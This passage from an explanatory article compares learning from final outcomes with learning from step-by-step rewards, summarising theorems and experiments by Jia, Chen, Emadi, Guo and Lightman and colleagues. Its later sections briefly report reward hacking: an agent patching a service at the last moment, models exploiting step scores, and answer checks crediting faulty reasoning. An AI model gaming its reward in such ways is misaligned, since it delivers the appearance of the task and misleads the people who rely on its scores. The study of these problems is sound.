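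It is surprising that this works, because a reward model can predict totals correctly while making large errors on individual steps, as long as those errors cancel. The proof relies on the Markov property, meaning that what happens after a state does not depend on how the agent got there. If the model's errors before a common state varied from episode to episode, the errors after it could not adjust to cancel them, and some totals would be wrong. So a model that fits the totals well can't have errors that vary much on either side of any common state.

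Two kinds of feedback can be equivalent "up to polynomial factors" and still require very different amounts of data in practice. Because of the factor T³, the guarantee for 100 steps requires 1,000 times as much data as the guarantee for 10 steps. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, a shared reward took about 100 times as many episodes as separate rewards, yet the two would count as equivalent. Jia and colleagues leave open how much of the T³ factor a better analysis could remove.

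The theorem is also less useful for language models than for tasks where many paths lead through the same states, such as some in robotics. If each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, different texts never lead to the same state. The coverage coefficient then becomes the million-fold ratio for complete sequences, as Jia and colleagues note.

### Making step rewards out of outcomes

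A designer who can restart an episode partway through can calculate step rewards from outcomes alone. The method starts with any reference policy μ. From a given state, run μ many times and average the returns to estimate the state's value V(s). Then do the same after taking a particular action first, which gives Q(s, a). The difference is the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage under μ as the reward at each step leaves the best policy unchanged. The expected sum of advantages along a new policy's path equals that policy's expected return minus a constant, the expected return of μ. This is potential-based shaping again, with the value under μ as the potential, so a last-moment trick remains the best policy if it was the best under the original reward.

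Some methods for training language models use Q itself as the step reward, which can favour the wrong policy. Suppose going left earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while going right earns nothing now and 0.6 on the next step, so left is better. The Q-values are 1 and 0 along the left path, and 0.6 and 0.6 along the right path. The right path therefore scores 1.2 against the left path's 1, because its 0.6 reward is counted twice. If μ goes left, the advantage is 0 for left and −0.4 for right, which ranks them correctly.

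### When outcomes are much worse

An agent that has to collect its own data faces a harder problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that needs only about T times as many episodes as a comparable one with step rewards. It assumes that a single dataset could cover all the policies under consideration. They also show that an agent can fail completely if it first fits a reward model and then explores as if the model were right, because it may never collect the data that would correct the model. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value estimates together.

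They then construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes far more episodes than learning from step rewards. The reward depends on d unknown parameters. With step rewards, a learner needs about d²/ε² episodes. With outcomes alone, any algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially with d, even when it is given an exact model of how the environment responds. Doubling d roughly quadruples the first number and squares the second. The upper bound just described implies that this can happen only where coverage is poor. The gap arises because step rewards have a simple mathematical form that lets the learner predict rewards for actions it has never tried, and the sum of those rewards no longer has that form.

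Distance from the outcome can create a different limit. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many outcomes it takes to tell whether step t of a process was good or bad. Each later step blurs the difference, so only a fraction η of the statistical signal survives it. To keep the total error rate at e, a test needs at least

(1 − e)² / (η^(T−t) × Δ²)

outcomes, where Δ² is the strength of the signal immediately after step t. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million outcomes, the test can reach back about 110 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven.

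However, a step with no visible effect on the outcome may also matter little to it. Suppose a system is in a good or a bad state and switches with probability 0.025 at each step, which gives η ≈ 0.9. Being in the good state rather than the bad one 110 steps before the end raises the chance of a good ending by only about a third of a percentage point, so an agent rewarded for the final state loses little by ignoring the difference.

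The limit is more serious when one mistake ruins the result, as in a proof. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps completes 37 per cent of 100-step proofs, but one that errs on 5 per cent of steps completes only 0.6 per cent and so has very few successes to learn from.

Emadi proposes checking the process partway through. After a check, the signal from earlier steps no longer has to last until the end, so the longest stretch without a check determines the difficulty. If every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks work best. In an example with 50 manufacturing stages, η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 items, the final test can pick up a signal from only about 47 stages back, and one check halfway through is enough for the rest.

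Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proposes a much smaller gap for a different task, training a verifier to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. According to the thesis, a verifier trained on outcome labels needs about T/ln T times as many examples as one trained on step labels, where T is the number of steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The gap arises when, for example, 20 solvers have the same overall success rate but each makes extra mistakes at a different step. Step labels quickly show which step is weak, while the final answers look the same for all 20. The gap would disappear if differences in reasoning always showed up in the answers.

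The two error bounds in Guo's theorem differ only by logarithms, so they don't produce this ratio by themselves. Better evidence comes from a measurement on MATH, a set of competition problems whose solutions averaged 14.3 steps, where outcome supervision took 4.8 times as many examples. Guo's formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels. But the measurement covers only one average length, so it doesn't show how the ratio grows with T.

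### Do these results conflict?

They mostly answer different questions:

| Result | What the learner has to do | Main condition | Extra cost of seeing only outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Choose a policy from recorded episodes | Good coverage | At most a power of T |
| Chen and colleagues, upper bound | Find a policy by exploring | Good coverage is possible | About a factor of T |
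| Chen and colleagues, lower bound | Find a policy by exploring | Poor coverage, simple step rewards | Exponential in d |
| Emadi | Judge one early step | Later steps blur the signal | Exponential in the distance to the outcome |
| Guo | Learn to check solutions | Different reasoning can give the same answers | About T/ln T |

Guo's ratio is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem because T/ln T grows more slowly than T. Emadi's result looks harder to reconcile with the theorem. Emadi attributes the difference to coverage, which can get exponentially worse in long processes.

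But coverage can't be the whole explanation. Recorded data can easily cover the system with a good and a bad state, since it has only two states, yet the signal still decays exponentially. The two methods also use different information. Emadi's test compares only final outcomes, while Jia and colleagues' learner also uses the states in between. It can use those states to estimate how often the system switches, then calculate the small effect of an early step without having to detect that effect in the outcomes.

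The results also differ in what a step label adds. Efroni, Jia and Chen and their colleagues study problems where every step has a reward but the learner sees only the total. When only the final state is rewarded, seeing the reward for each step adds nothing, because every earlier reward is zero. Emadi and Guo instead compare outcomes with labels that mark whether each step was correct, which add information even when only the final state counts.

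### What experiments have found

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on step labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and the team trained a reward model on the labels. Given many solutions to each new problem, the model picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of a set of MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

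The training sets for these two reward models were quite different, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. These all trained on the same solutions, labelled by the large reward model. For an incorrect solution, the step labels stopped at the first mistake, so the only extra information they gave was the location of that mistake. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found similar final performance from both kinds of feedback, but on easier, grade-school problems.

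Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. In later work that did use reward models for this training, the advantage of step scores is less clear. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, training was faster with step scores than with final answers until the model learned to exploit the step scores. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which Jia and colleagues cite, learned directly from outcomes.

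There is also evidence that current algorithms cause part of the difficulty. Emadi cites Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose value networks, trained on outcomes, gave nearly the same prediction for all early steps of a solution. Emadi argues that this may be the best possible prediction when the signal is missing. But Kazemnejad and colleagues got better results by restarting from intermediate steps and averaging the outcomes, which is close to the advantage method above. Restarting takes more runs but no step labels, so the outcomes must have contained more information than the value networks extracted.

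### An honest score

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the score measures what the designer wants. They show how much data sparse feedback requires, but they don't address how easily an agent can exploit it. In the service example with a final-state reward, an agent that repairs the service properly, instead of patching it at step 96, has a regret of 0.25 in every episode. An algorithm with a better regret bound would therefore be guaranteed to learn the patch sooner.

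Guo allows for wrong step labels, but only for random errors. At the 5 to 8 per cent error rate in Lightman and colleagues' data, random errors would reduce the advantage of process supervision by about a quarter. The errors that agents exploit are systematic. In Lightman and colleagues' comparison, for example, checking the final answer gave full credit to solutions that reached it through faulty reasoning. The large reward model could catch some of these solutions, and a judge trained on its outcome labels was noticeably better than one trained on final-answer checks, although both methods gave one label per solution.
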